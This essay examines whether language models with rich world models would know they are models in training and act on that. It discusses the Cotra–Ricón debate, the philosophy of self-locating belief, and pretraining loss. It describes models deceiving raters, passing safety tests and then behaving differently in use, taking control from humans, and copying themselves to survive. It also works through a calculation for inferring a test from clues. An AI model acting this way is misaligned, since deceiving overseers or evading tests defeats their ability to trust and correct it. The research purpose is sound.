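# Does a large world model imply situational awareness or agency?

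## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. A program can hardly do this well without learning a good deal about the world the texts describe. Researchers use the term "world model" for whatever inside the program makes its predictions possible. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether a system with a very good world model would also know about itself: that it is software, that a company is training it, and that people are grading its work. Some expect that it would, while others think this takes a further step that ordinary training does not bring about. They also disagree about whether such a system would pursue goals, or could answer questions and design machines without having any.

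Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures* (July 2022) that the usual methods, pushed far enough, would produce a model that understood its own training very well. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, disagreed in an appendix to *Set Sail For Fail?* (August 2022). "It is one thing to know about the world in general", he wrote, and quite another to infer that you are an agent in training. He could imagine a system that did general science and engineering with no agency and no concept of itself.

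### How a model learns

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training changes them little by little, and the dispute is about what the accumulated changes produce.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. For the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model receives the first five words and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If "Paris" gets 0.2, the error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that number, about 1.61. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and nobody tells the model what a capital is. If "Paris" gets 0.25 the next time, the loss falls to 1.39. A model with only this training is called a base model, and the usual example is the original GPT-3,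 which OpenAI presented in 2020.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can use the same learning rule. To make an assistant, developers might collect ten thousand exchanges in which someone asks a question and gets a good answer. In one of them, the question is "What are you?" and the answer says that the speaker is a language model and names its maker. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that answer, but this doesn't show whether it has learned anything beyond the sentence.

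In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers rather than by copying text. The model gets a problem, say 17 × 24, and writes several answers. A program gives a point to each answer that ends in 408 and nothing to the rest, and training makes whatever led to a point more likely. Researchers call the points reward. When no program can check the answers, people compare them, and a second model learns to predict people's preferences and assigns the reward. This variant is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

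### Cotra's Alex

Cotra presents her argument through a story about a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist could do from a desk. Alex takes in an image of a computer screen and outputs keystrokes. It first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on a wide range of tasks, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems, playing chess and StarCraft, writing software, answering people's questions and giving business advice. Some of the reward comes from game scores and automatic checks, but much of it comes from human judgment.

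She assumes that this recipe scales up to a model that can advance science on its own, that the company races ahead, and that it takes only the obvious safety precautions. She does not claim that the last two assumptions are true, and she thinks the story is very unlikely to happen exactly as described, but she wants to explore what would follow if the assumptions held.

Cotra first concludes that Alex would understand its situation, because its training is full of clues. People rate its work and talk to it, and their reactions reveal what they want and where they go wrong. Magma would want Alex to know that it is a model, because that would make it a better assistant. Alex's jobs include machine-learning research, so it must understand in detail how people build systems like it. It can also read descriptions of its own design. Cotra thinks "I am a machine learning model" would be about as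 obvious to Alex as the fact that objects fall, and would not take a flash of insight. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks.

In Ajeya Cotra's scenario, the human raters who train a model called Alex make mistakes, so a pleasing falsehood will sometimes get more reward than the truth. A capable planner that knows how it is scored will do best by looking good to the raters, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". The harm is limited in the laboratory. But once the company has deployed many copies of Alex and people can no longer follow what the copies do, the surest way to get high reward, or to achieve almost any other goal, is to take control away from humans.

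She argues for self-knowledge mostly on the grounds that the clues are there and Alex reasons well enough to put them together. This is better support for the claim that Alex could develop self-knowledge than for the claim that it would. For the second claim, she also needs training to favour a model that does put the clues together, and Ricón objects to this step.

### Ricón's reply

Ricón takes AI risk seriously. In the main part of his essay, he argues that a hostile system could be dangerous even without exotic technology. He accepts that companies will build larger models, that these models will do research, and that nobody will pay special attention to the extreme cases. He also expects companies to turn such models into agents, because agents are more productive. He says the rest of the analysis would follow if Alex had situational awareness, but he does not see how a competent, creative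 model would acquire it.

He argues that one does get a system that knows machine learning. It can explain the field and its history, propose better designs, and use the readings from a training run to decide whether to stop it. None of this requires the concept that "it" is a model too. He finds the same unexplained jump in a short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a system suddenly acquires an "I". He is most troubled by the claim that Alex would understand its own reward as a thing in the world. He contrasts this with a self-driving car, whose software may never be explicitly taught the car's weight but will encode it anyway, because weight affects the lag between braking and slowing down. He sees nothing comparable that would make a model encode itself, and he adds an argument based on what stays constant during training.

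Ricón grants that some setting of Alex's weights would make it behave one way in training and another way in use. But he thinks gradient descent is extremely unlikely to reach those weights, because nothing rewards the model for moving toward them, and because a model with no cue to tell training from use could not act on the difference.

People who read Ricón's draft pushed back. He had himself raised an awkward case from simulated evolution. A researcher kept pausing the simulation to test the digital organisms and removed those that multiplied too fast. Selection then favoured organisms that hid their fast multiplication during the test and continued it outside. Ricón replied that this kind of culling differs from training on human feedback. If developers discard every model that fails a safety test and breed from the rest, the real objective becomes passing the test, and he could see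 hiding emerge. Human feedback, he thinks, pulls a model towards doing what the examples show. Ivan Vendrov, one of the readers, asked why evolution could find treacherous weights and gradient descent could not, when both favour whatever looks good and safe to people. Ricón's reply does not really answer this, because it assumes that raters reward what they want, and Cotra's argument starts from the cases where they don't.

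Carl Shulman, another reader, pointed to findings from the AI company Anthropic that language models can predict fairly well which questions they can answer. Ricón accepted the findings but thought little followed from them. Suppose, he said, that a model is trained on many games but not on Stratego. Asked whether it can play Stratego, it detects that its answers are uncertain and replies "not very well". Asked how it could improve, it answers "practice", because people in its training text recommend that. Asked how it would improve if it were a machine-learning model, it answers "more training examples". Each answer comes from general knowledge about games, learners and models. To distinguish role-play from real situational awareness, Ricón would ask the model which of its neurons responds most to a given input, and he predicts that it would make up a number.

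The Stratego example is good, but the neuron test is poor because people know who they are without being able to report on any of their neurons. Failing the test would show that a model cannot inspect its own workings, but it might still know that it is a model, which company is training it and what the raters like.

Ricón ended by inviting an outsider to clarify the dispute. Cotra answered him on a podcast in 2023. She accepted that such a system is possible, but not that training would produce it by default. In a follow-up post that year, Ricón concluded that he and Cotra were each restating a prior belief.

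### What "situational awareness" means

Part of the difficulty is the term "situational awareness", which Cotra uses for a cluster of skills: making predictions about yourself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the forces that shaped you and the actors who have power over you, and understanding how your actions affect them. She treats it as a matter of degree. Characters controlled by a video game's software are at the bottom, because they show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. Given the right prompt, GPT-3 could say that it was a language model from OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text about its own design and training data, so she counts its knowledge as superficial. Laboratory mice may have some sense of self and some understanding that humans control their surroundings, without any notion of an experiment. Dogs understand that stealing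 food is safer when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren make subtler inferences of this sort about their teachers, and Alex would have much more situational awareness than the schoolchildren.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, replace the spectrum with three conditions. A model is situationally aware if it

1. knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, from training through testing to use;
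2. can recognise which of these stages it is in, where the stages differ at all;
3. holds this knowledge as knowledge about itself, which they call self-locating knowledge.

In an appendix they offer a formal version, which they don't claim is particularly good. A model *M* knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every phrasing of the question whether the proposition is true. The third condition then requires that if *M* knows that the output *ŷ* would earn the highest reward for the input *x*, then *M*(*x*) = *ŷ*. This is much stronger than the version in words, because it requires the model to act on its knowledge, and specifically to act for reward. A model that knew which answer the raters would like best, but gave a less popular one because it was true, would fail the condition.

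*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also includes action in its definition of situational awareness, though more loosely. It defines situational awareness as the skill of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the model itself and its current context, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. The relevant knowledge includes how humans will react to the model's behaviour. Ricón objects that this definition conflates a general understanding of people, which he agreed models already had to a reasonable degree, with knowledge of oneself as a thing in the world, which he thought they lacked.

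Later papers still define situational awareness differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) follows Laine and colleagues (2024) in requiring self-knowledge, the ability to tell testing from use, and sensible action on both. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels, from identifying oneself as an AI to predicting one's own behaviour. The fourth is reasoning about one's future modification. *AwarenessBench* (2026) puts a model's awareness of itself in a separate category and uses "situational awareness" only for awareness of the environment, so a model's knowledge that it is a model does not count. Two researchers using different definitions can therefore agree on every observation and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is situationally aware.

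Situational awareness here means that a model knows it is a model, knows how people train, test and use it and which of these is happening now, and can act on that knowledge. "Knowledge" does not imply consciousness. Ricón sets that question aside, as do Ngo and colleagues.

Ricón uses "agent" to mean a system that acts on the world, observes the effects and responds to them, unlike an oracle, which answers a question and then does nothing further. Almost any program in a feedback loop fits that definition. The narrower sense that matters for the argument is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world and would choose differently if those effects changed.

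### Four claims

With the terms fixed, the question comes apart into four claims about a system.

- World knowledge: it knows much about the world, including how people build and train models.
- Self-knowledge: it knows that it is one of those models, and that it is in training now.
- Use: this knowledge about itself makes a difference to what it does.
- Agency: it is an agent in the narrower sense.

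A model that can continue any textbook, and that treats the chapter on training language models just as it treats the one on volcanoes, has world knowledge but no self-knowledge or agency. If it could also report reliably, however it was asked, what it is and whether it is in training, but its other outputs stayed the same, it would have self-knowledge without using it. A medical question-answering model uses self-knowledge if it is more cautious about April's drug approvals because its training text ends in March. It is still not an agent if it would give the same answers whatever people did with them. A controller for a regional power grid could have agency without self-knowledge. It has a detailed model of weather, demand and ageing cables, and it throws switches to influence what happens next, but it has no representation of the computer it runs on.

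The claims are not wholly independent, since a system cannot use self-knowledge that it lacks. But a system without self-knowledge can easily appear to use it. For example, a model may behave differently in a test merely because the questions are of a familiar kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted and identifies the core problem as the difficulty of distinguishing pattern recognition from real self-knowledge.

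The stories in which a model deceives its trainers require self-knowledge, use of that knowledge, and agency. Alex has to know that people are judging it, adjust its behaviour accordingly, and do so for the sake of later outcomes. Berglund and colleagues worry that a model that recognised a safety test could pass it the first time it saw it and then behave differently in use, so nobody would notice that the test hadn't worked. They add that the most dangerous cases also require goals at odds with those of the developers and an ability to plan far ahead. These stories don't work without self-knowledge, which is why Ricón focused entirely on it. Other dangers would remain without it, because a system that somebody has deliberately given a destructive goal, as in the main part of his essay, has no need to deceive its trainers.

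### "The way current systems are trained", in 2022 and in 2026

Ricón and Cotra both argued about the training methods of their day, but not quite the same ones. Ricón names GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E, and Gato, a DeepMind model that had learned to play video games, caption pictures and steer a robot arm by imitating recorded examples. All of these learned by prediction or imitation. He also discusses human feedback, but as a way to gradually nudge an existing model. Cotra's argument centers on reinforcement learning on hard and varied tasks. She could point to existing models that had used each part of her method, but nobody had yet combined the parts at the scale she described. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues still noted that fine-tuning, in which they included human feedback, made up a very small part of the training data.

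By 2026 that has changed. Leading developers still begin with pretraining and then fine-tune, but they follow this with extensive reinforcement learning, much of it on programming, mathematics and computer work, where a program can often check the result. Some of this reinforcement learning takes place in an agent loop, a program that repeatedly passes the model's outputs to tools and returns the results to the model. Developers publish little about the proportions, but this process is much closer to Alex's training than to GPT-3's, so both authors may have been right about different systems. GPT-3's lack of knowledge about itself is evidence about text prediction at one scale. If a 2026 assistant describes its own training correctly, that reflects the whole training sequence and doesn't by itself show which stage the knowledge came from.

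## How does knowing about the world differ from knowing which thing in it you are?

Ricón's objection to Cotra resembles an argument made in 1979 by the American philosophers John Perry and David Lewis, that a person could know any number of facts about the world and still not know which person in it they were. Neither was writing about computers, but their examples help show what a model would have to know besides machine learning.

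### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that someone was making a mess, but he only stopped and straightened the sack when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

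It is hard to say what John Perry came to believe without using the word "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess doesn't explain why he stopped, because he could have believed that and walked on if he had forgotten his own name. It explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Descriptions such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store" fail for the same reason. Perry also imagines seeing the messy shopper in a mirror at the end of the aisle, not recognising himself, and thinking "he is making a mess". This belief is true and about the right man, but it makes him walk faster instead of stopping.

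Philosophers call words like "I", "now" and "here" indexicals, because they refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. Perry calls them essential because replacing them with other terms leaves a person's action unexplained. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon stays in his chair until he thinks "it starts now". Suppose a man is lost beside a lake described in a hiking guide he wrote, and he takes a true-false exam before and after he gets his bearings. His answers about the heights of the mountains would be the same both times, and he would change his answers only to sentences such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me". An exam without such sentences can't show whether he knows where he is. Similarly, a high score on questions about machine learning can't show that a model knows it is a model.

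Ignorance like Perry's may be possible even for someone who knows every fact about the world. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know everything that is true of their world, including where each god lives and what he throws. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thinks it possible that neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

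The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) concedes that such cases have to be strange, because ordinary people nearly always have some description that fits only them. It puts more weight on another of Perry's examples, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. The hikers agree about who is under attack, but the one under attack curls up into a ball and the other runs for help. This case isn't strange, and the hikers still differ in some way that their shared beliefs about the world don't capture.

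### Positions instead of worlds

Lewis's remedy starts from a common account of belief. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and to believe something is to rule out the worlds in which it is false. A person who learns that a certain glue dissolves in acetone rules out every world where it doesn't. The gods have ruled out every world but one, so on this account they have nothing more to learn.

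Lewis proposes that beliefs rule out positions within worlds. Philosophers call such a position a centred world and write it as a triple ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩, for a world, a time and an individual. For a god who knows his world *w* and the time *t*, two triples remain:

⟨*w*, *t*, god on the tallest mountain⟩ and ⟨*w*, *t*, god on the coldest mountain⟩

No fact about *w* can remove either position, because both contain the same *w*. "I am on the tallest mountain" removes one of them. Ordinary beliefs still fit the scheme, since the fact about glue either keeps every position in a world or removes them all. Lewis says that to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself, and he calls such belief *de se*, or about oneself.

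Perry prefers to treat what people believe as ordinary facts, and to distinguish those facts from the state a believer is in. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will check their cart, though each has a belief about a different person. A believer can also stay in the same state while the world changes, as when Rip Van Winkle wakes after twenty years and still thinks he is a young man. A language model that had memorised "my training is still going on" could make the same mistake. If its weights stopped changing on release, the sentence would be false in every later conversation.

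To explain how people find out their position, Lewis borrows another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is stuck in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he can't work out who or where he is from the books alone. He can also see the shelves in front of him. If the books convince him that exactly one person in the world has this view, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is on the sixth floor. His inference relies mostly on general knowledge, but it has to start from one belief of another kind, about what is in front of him. Lewis compares general knowledge to a map with no dot showing where the map is. The missing dot doesn't make the map wrong about the countryside, and Lewis doesn't think the gap between the two kinds of knowledge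 is unbridgeable.

In the dispute about Alex, Ricón is right that knowledge of machine learning, however detailed, doesn't amount to knowing that you are a model. But Cotra can answer that a system with a rich world model needs only a small addition to know this about itself. The text a language model is currently processing could play the part of Lingens's view of the shelves, though whether the model treats that text as evidence about itself is a further question.

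### Could a system do without the "I"?

Some philosophers deny that Perry and Lewis found anything special. Millikan (1990) argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* that indexicals such as "I" aren't essential for action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she imagines creatures that have no word like "I", each of which has a private name that it uses in all its thoughts about itself and in no others. This shows that the word isn't necessary, but the creatures still have a special way of thinking about themselves.

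Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. In one of their examples, a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When he realises that they are the same man, he stops searching and speaks to Superman. The story has the same structure as Perry's, but "I" plays no special part in it, so perhaps Perry's case is just another familiar instance of someone knowing one thing under two names without making the connection. According to the encyclopedia, this might spare us a new theory of what beliefs are about, but thinking of someone as yourself could still be a distinctive way of thinking of them.

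Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, also try to explain action without first-person beliefs. François believes that François is about to be shot and that François will be safe if he ducks. He wants François not to be shot, so he ducks. Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave out the belief "I am François." A friend across the room may have the same beliefs and desire but can't make François duck. On their model, people form intentions about all sorts of people, and an intention leads to action when it matches something the person who has it can do. They offer this as a proof that action could work without first-person beliefs, not as an account of how humans act. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he meant.

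A difficulty with the François story is that something has to connect the thought "François ducks" to the muscles of this particular body. Cappelen and Dever can answer that the connection could be wiring rather than a belief, and they are probably right. But then the wiring makes the connection that the belief "I am François" was supposed to make.

If Cappelen and Dever are right, a system like Ricón's imagined scientist, with no concept of itself, could still act on facts about itself, provided that what it knows about "the model made by this company" has the right connection to its own outputs. The lack of a self-concept would therefore not rule out Cotra's scenario unless that connection were also missing.

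### A sentence addressed to the model

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines whether AI models might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power. He adapts the distinction from Ricón's follow-up post, separating general information about the objective world, including how machine learning works, from self-locating information, such as a model's knowledge that it is this sort of model and that this laboratory is training it now on this reward signal. He finds it very plausible that advanced models will absorb a great deal of general information. He leans towards expecting them to gain self-locating information too, but is less sure, especially where a model learns only to predict text.

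He adds that a model that intends to deceive might need little self-locating knowledge. It could conclude that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably do best by performing well in training and learning the details later. The model would still have to locate itself to the extent of believing it is in training, but it wouldn't need to know its name, its maker or the date.

In a footnote, Carlsmith writes a sentence for any model that might be learning to predict his text. He tells the model that it is a language model currently in training at OpenAI, with a certain architecture, on a certain server in Microsoft's cloud. He then admits that he made up the details and that Google might be training the model instead. He leaves open what a model should conclude.

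A model should conclude very little from the sentence alone. The same words reach OpenAI's models, Google's models, people reading the report, and any released assistant asked to summarise it. Imagine a printer who stamps "you are here" at the same spot on every copy of a map. The stamp is correct only for people standing at that spot. Likewise, Carlsmith's details about the company and the server could be correct for a given reader only by accident.

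The more general part of the sentence is safer, since whatever is predicting the next token of a long text is very likely a language model. But a system with a good world model could work that out without reading Carlsmith's footnote. To apply it to itself, the system would also need the premise "I am predicting the next token of this text", which no text can supply. It could just as well store the footnote as a fact about something Carlsmith wrote, with "you" meaning some unspecified reader, and predict the words just as accurately. So finding such sentences in a model's training data doesn't show that the model has applied them to itself.

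### What the world model supplies: a calculation

The missing step is easier to see with numbers. All the numbers here are invented.

A system is considering whether the text it is processing occurs in training, in a test, or in ordinary use. Suppose that out of every million texts that models of this kind process, 700,000 occur in training, 50,000 in tests and 250,000 in ordinary use. The text describes an unlocked payroll account and includes the suspiciously convenient detail that nobody is monitoring it. Suppose that clues like this appear in 0.1% of training texts, 4% of test texts and 0.12% of texts in ordinary use.

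| Where the text occurs | Texts per million | Share with the clue | Texts with the clue | Probability given the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 700,000 | 0.1% | 700 | 23% |
| Test | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 | 67% |
| Use | 250,000 | 0.12% | 300 | 10% |

There are 3,000 texts with the clue, and 2,000 of them are tests. The clue raises the probability of a test from 5% to 67%. In the usual notation:

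P(test | clue) = (0.05 × 0.04) / (0.70 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.002 / 0.003 ≈ 0.67

Every number in this calculation comes from the world model's knowledge of how developers build tests, what users write, and how much text models process at each stage. A safety researcher who found the same text in a pile of printouts could do the same calculation and conclude that the text probably came from a test, but she would not conclude that anyone was testing her.

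To get from "this text is probably from a test" to "I am probably in a test", the system needs the further premise that this is the text it is processing now. It also has to treat its own case as typical of the group it has counted, and the choice of group affects the answer. Suppose it learns that it is a very popular product, and that models like it process ten times as many texts in use as the table assumes. Then 3,000 texts with the clue come from use, and the probability of a test falls to 2,000 out of 5,700, or 35%. The system can make this correction only if it knows which model it is.

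Lewis thought that probability theory would need very little change to handle beliefs about which thing in the world you are, because one could spread probabilities over positions within worlds instead of over worlds. One complication, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that under the standard rule for updating on evidence, a claim that has become certain stays certain. This works for a claim about the atomic number of lead, but "it is not yet noon" becomes false at noon. A system that followed the rule and became certain during training that it was in training would stay certain of it after release. Philosophers have proposed several repairs but have not agreed on one.

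A language model might simply have learned to be careful around payroll accounts that nobody is monitoring, without doing this calculation.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Developers train assistants to say that they are language models, so the statement alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. In the 2023 podcast, which Ricón quotes on Nintil, Cotra compared models' self-knowledge to their arithmetic. GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4 but couldn't reliably carry the tens in a longer sum. Later models seemed to have learned rules, which they applied imperfectly. She guessed that the models of early 2023 had still only memorised facts about themselves. They could usually say who had trained them, but it was unclear whether they understood this well enough to apply it in new ways.

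Carlsmith sees merit in both sides. He grants that GPT-4 might hold "I'm GPT-4" merely as the right response to a certain kind of question, unconnected to the rest of what it knows. If GPT-4 does lack situational awareness, it still does many sophisticated things, so perhaps more capable successors could lack it too. But he distrusts the quick dismissal that a model has "just memorized that". If the supposed memory fits into everything else the model does as coherently as real understanding would, he thinks we should assume by default that something like understanding is there. He adds that people often deny that models "really" reason or plan without saying what they expect a model to fail at, and that the predictions they did make have held up poorly.

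His warning is fair, but it proves less about self-description than about reasoning. Someone who denies that a model can do arithmetic has to explain how it gets new sums right. The answer "I'm GPT-4" needs no such explanation, because the model's developers supplied it. Carlsmith's argument is also conditional, and a short conversation with a model about its identity doesn't show whether the condition holds.

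It can also be unclear what "I" refers to. The blog post *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* argues that asking whether GPT is situationally aware is a badly posed question, because a base model can produce many different characters and is hard to treat as a single speaker. The post discusses Sydney, the character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. A user asked the chatbot to translate a text, and it refused after a web search showed that the text was about Sydney. The post speculates that the software added the search results to the prompt, and that the model continued the exchange as an upset teenager might because its training text was full of such reactions. On this account, the model only had to match the name in the search results with the name of the character it was writing.

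Information about Sydney changed the chatbot's behaviour, so the chatbot was doing more than reciting facts. But the relevant facts may all have been in the prompt, and a novelist can make a character take offence at a newspaper article in the same way. A stronger test would leave the crucial fact out of the prompt, so that the model has to supply it from its training.

### Three abilities and how to test for them

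One division that helps in designing such tests separates self-knowledge, introspection and self-location.

"Self-knowledge" here has a narrower meaning than in the four claims set out earlier. It means what a system knows about the model with a certain name, whether or not it knows that it is that model. Testers can measure it with an exam, as long as they vary the wording and include problems that require reasoning. For example, they might describe a dozen events and ask which happened too late to be in the model's training text.

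Introspection means access to facts about oneself without having read about them or inferred them from one's behaviour. To test for it, one could train two similar models, A and B, on nearly the same text, and ask both to predict which questions A will answer correctly. If A predicts better, published information about A can't be the reason, because B was trained on it too. Ricón's question about neurons is a very hard introspection test.

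Self-location is the link between what a system believes about the named model and what the system itself does. One test is whether the system prepares for longer conversations when it learns that model M will soon face them, or only stores the fact. The other two abilities can exist without this link. A text predictor could read thousands of papers about itself and become unusually good at predicting what researchers will find inside it, yet it might still treat all this as one more subject, like volcanoes. The link can also exist without much self-knowledge. A chatty video game companion could know almost nothing about what it was because its developers had removed every mention of neural networks from its training text. It would still have the link if it became more talkative on hearing that its makers now reward long conversations.

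Testers could check for self-location in a new model whose training text includes an interview and a forum thread. In the interview, an engineer explains that the company will replace the home towns of people who request privacy with the word "removed", starting with this model. In the thread, some people mention that they have made the request. After training, the testers prompt the model with "My name is [one of their names] and I live in". A model that has learned these facts only as facts about the company will continue with a plausible town, while one that connects them with its own predictions will put more probability on "removed".

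The test needs a control, because a model might simply associate privacy requests with the word "removed". The training text should therefore also include people who made the request to every company except the model's maker. If "removed" becomes more likely only for people who wrote to the maker, recitation is a poor explanation, as long as the training text never contains the finished sentence for any of the names. The testers can make the task harder by having the engineer describe the model without naming it. A failure would be less informative than a success, since the model might have failed to learn one of the two texts or to combine them, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it knew.

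A test like this checks for self-knowledge, in the fuller sense of the four claims, and its use at the same time. Similarly, in the supermarket, Perry's new belief showed in what he did with the sack.

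## Does training on text prediction reward a model for knowing that it is a model?

Cotra needs training to favour a model that works out its own situation, and Ricón doubts that it does. For pretraining the dispute can be made fairly precise, because everything gradient descent does at this stage serves to lower one number, the average loss:

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁ ; θ)

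Here θ stands for all the model's weights, *N* is the number of tokens in the corpus, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given the text before it. If a text has three tokens with losses of 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, the average loss is 0.80.

Gradient descent shifts each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, so a weight stays where it is if changing it would not affect the probability of any token that actually came next. Except by luck, then, a model can learn what it is only if that knowledge improves its predictions or comes along with something else that does.

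The model also reads the true text throughout pretraining, whatever it predicts. If it predicts "London" after "The capital of France is", its next prediction is still based on the text with "Paris". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) contrasts it with ordinary use, where each token the model produces becomes part of its input. Ricón's argument depends on the fact that a model has no influence on its own input during pretraining.

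### Ricón's reconstruction

In his 2023 follow-up, Ricón wrote that he couldn't find a well-reasoned argument for the emergence of situational awareness, so he wrote one for the other side:

1. Some form of self-concept serves the model's goals and will help it get reward in certain cases.
2. Some setting of the weights would give the model situational awareness.
3. Gradient descent will find that setting, because it reduces the loss.
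4. Therefore the model will end up situationally aware.

He thinks the first step is the weakest. He considers the defence that a model able to deceive people could be far better at achieving almost any goal. This defence doesn't apply to pretraining, because a plan to deceive the developers next year doesn't help the model predict "Paris" as the next word now. For the first step to hold, a self-concept would have to improve next-token predictions.

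Ricón's first reply is that training may stop before self-knowledge appears if a model without it already does 99% of what its developers want and adding it would take ten times the effort. That is possible, but nobody knows the real figures. He cares more about his second reply, which he calls a heuristic behind his intuition. He argues that a model ignores whatever stays constant during training, and since it is the same model in every training example, it doesn't learn that it is a model. He hoped both sides might at least agree that pretraining alone would not produce situational awareness.

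### A fact that never varies

The heuristic has an exact version. Let *C* be the text so far, *X* the next token, and *M* the fact that a language model is doing the predicting. *M* holds for every training text, so its probability is 1 whatever the text says, and

P(*X* | *C*, *M*) = P(*X* and *M* | *C*) / P(*M* | *C*) = P(*X* | *C*)

A predictor that already gives every token its correct probability can't improve by taking *M* into account, because *M* carries zero bits of information about the next token once the text so far is known.

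The source of a text, by contrast, varies, so a predictor that knows the source will do better. For example, "I can't sleep" continues differently on a medical forum than on a song lyrics site. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated text from 32 grammars and sometimes put a label in front saying which grammar had produced it. The loss was substantially lower when the label was present during prediction. When it was missing, models trained with labels did no better on average than models trained without them. Given 50 or 100 tokens of text, both kinds of model could largely infer the grammar from the text alone.

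In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) did something similar with real web pages and a model with 1.5 billion weights. Putting each page's web address before its text lowered the loss from the start of training, while adding a quality score or a topic label made no clear difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained quality scores also help. Even information that varies from page to page may not improve prediction if it is too coarse or if the model can already infer it from the text.

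Fan and colleagues also ran a control that comes close to testing Ricón's heuristic. They put the same two markers, with nothing between them, in front of every text, and this had hardly any effect on learning. The evidence is indirect, because empty markers aren't a fact about the model. It is still relevant, because a fixed statement that a language model is reading would also be the same in every text.

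### Constants that shape the weights anyway

Ricón's own example of the self-driving car, whose software encodes the car's weight, does not fit his heuristic well. Apart from passengers and luggage, the car weighs the same on every drive. But software that starts with random settings brakes too late until training adjusts it to this particular car, and that adjustment encodes the constant weight.

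The same happens in language models. If a corpus ends in March 2026, the trained model will give a low probability to "2031" in the dateline of a news story. A model's own limits can also affect its weights. A model that can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time will learn to predict text even when a character's name appeared 3,000 tokens ago and is no longer in its input. But the car doesn't need a representation of itself as an object weighing 1,800 kilograms, because the weight can be implicit in the numbers that turn speed into brake pressure. A language model can also be well adapted to its limits without representing them as limits, or as its own. Ricón's heuristic is false as a claim about what affects the weights, but it could still be true of what the model represents as a fact about itself.

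A second weakness is that the equation describes a predictor that has finished learning. A model still in training has only estimates of the correct probabilities, and a fact that is constant across the corpus might help it improve them. In an appendix that they call speculative, Berglund and colleagues imagine a corpus that contains a paper on how its developers built a nearly identical corpus. Suppose the developers report that they deleted any document sharing a run of 2,000 tokens with another. If the model is reading a document that has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, what it has learned about copied text suggests that the match will continue, but the deletion rule implies that the next token must be different. The paper could also give the exact dates on which the developers collected text from each of 200 sources, which would be hard to work out from undated pages.

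Berglund and colleagues concede that a model would eventually learn to make the same predictions from many examples, and that this may always happen first. Another difficulty is that the model only needs to know that the text comes from the corpus the paper describes. Berglund and colleagues also note that a human researcher who had to predict the corpus would do better after reading the paper. She would gain exactly what the model gains, without being a language model. This knowledge is a kind of self-location, since it concerns the text in front of the reader, but it doesn't settle what kind of thing the reader is.

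The equation fails when the training data depend on the model. Ricón allows for this, imagining a model that has access to its own files during training while someone deletes files and crashes servers. Such a model could learn that copying itself helps it survive to the next round. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a more ordinary case, in which a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts each token of an ordinary text and is rewarded if the prediction is right. The model now predicts partly from its own reasoning, which may be bad, so it could predict better if it knew which of its arguments tend to go wrong. The corpus is the same as in ordinary pretraining, but the training is reinforcement learning, so this is not evidence about GPT-3.

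### Text about language models

The argument that ordinary pretraining rewards self-knowledge has to depend on what the corpus contains. In *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk to other researchers, Cotra (2023) says that how people train and use models is a part of the world that helps a model predict what it will see. Cotra argues that a model that understands its training process at more than a surface level can make better predictions, so there is "a kind of loss gradient" towards situational awareness.

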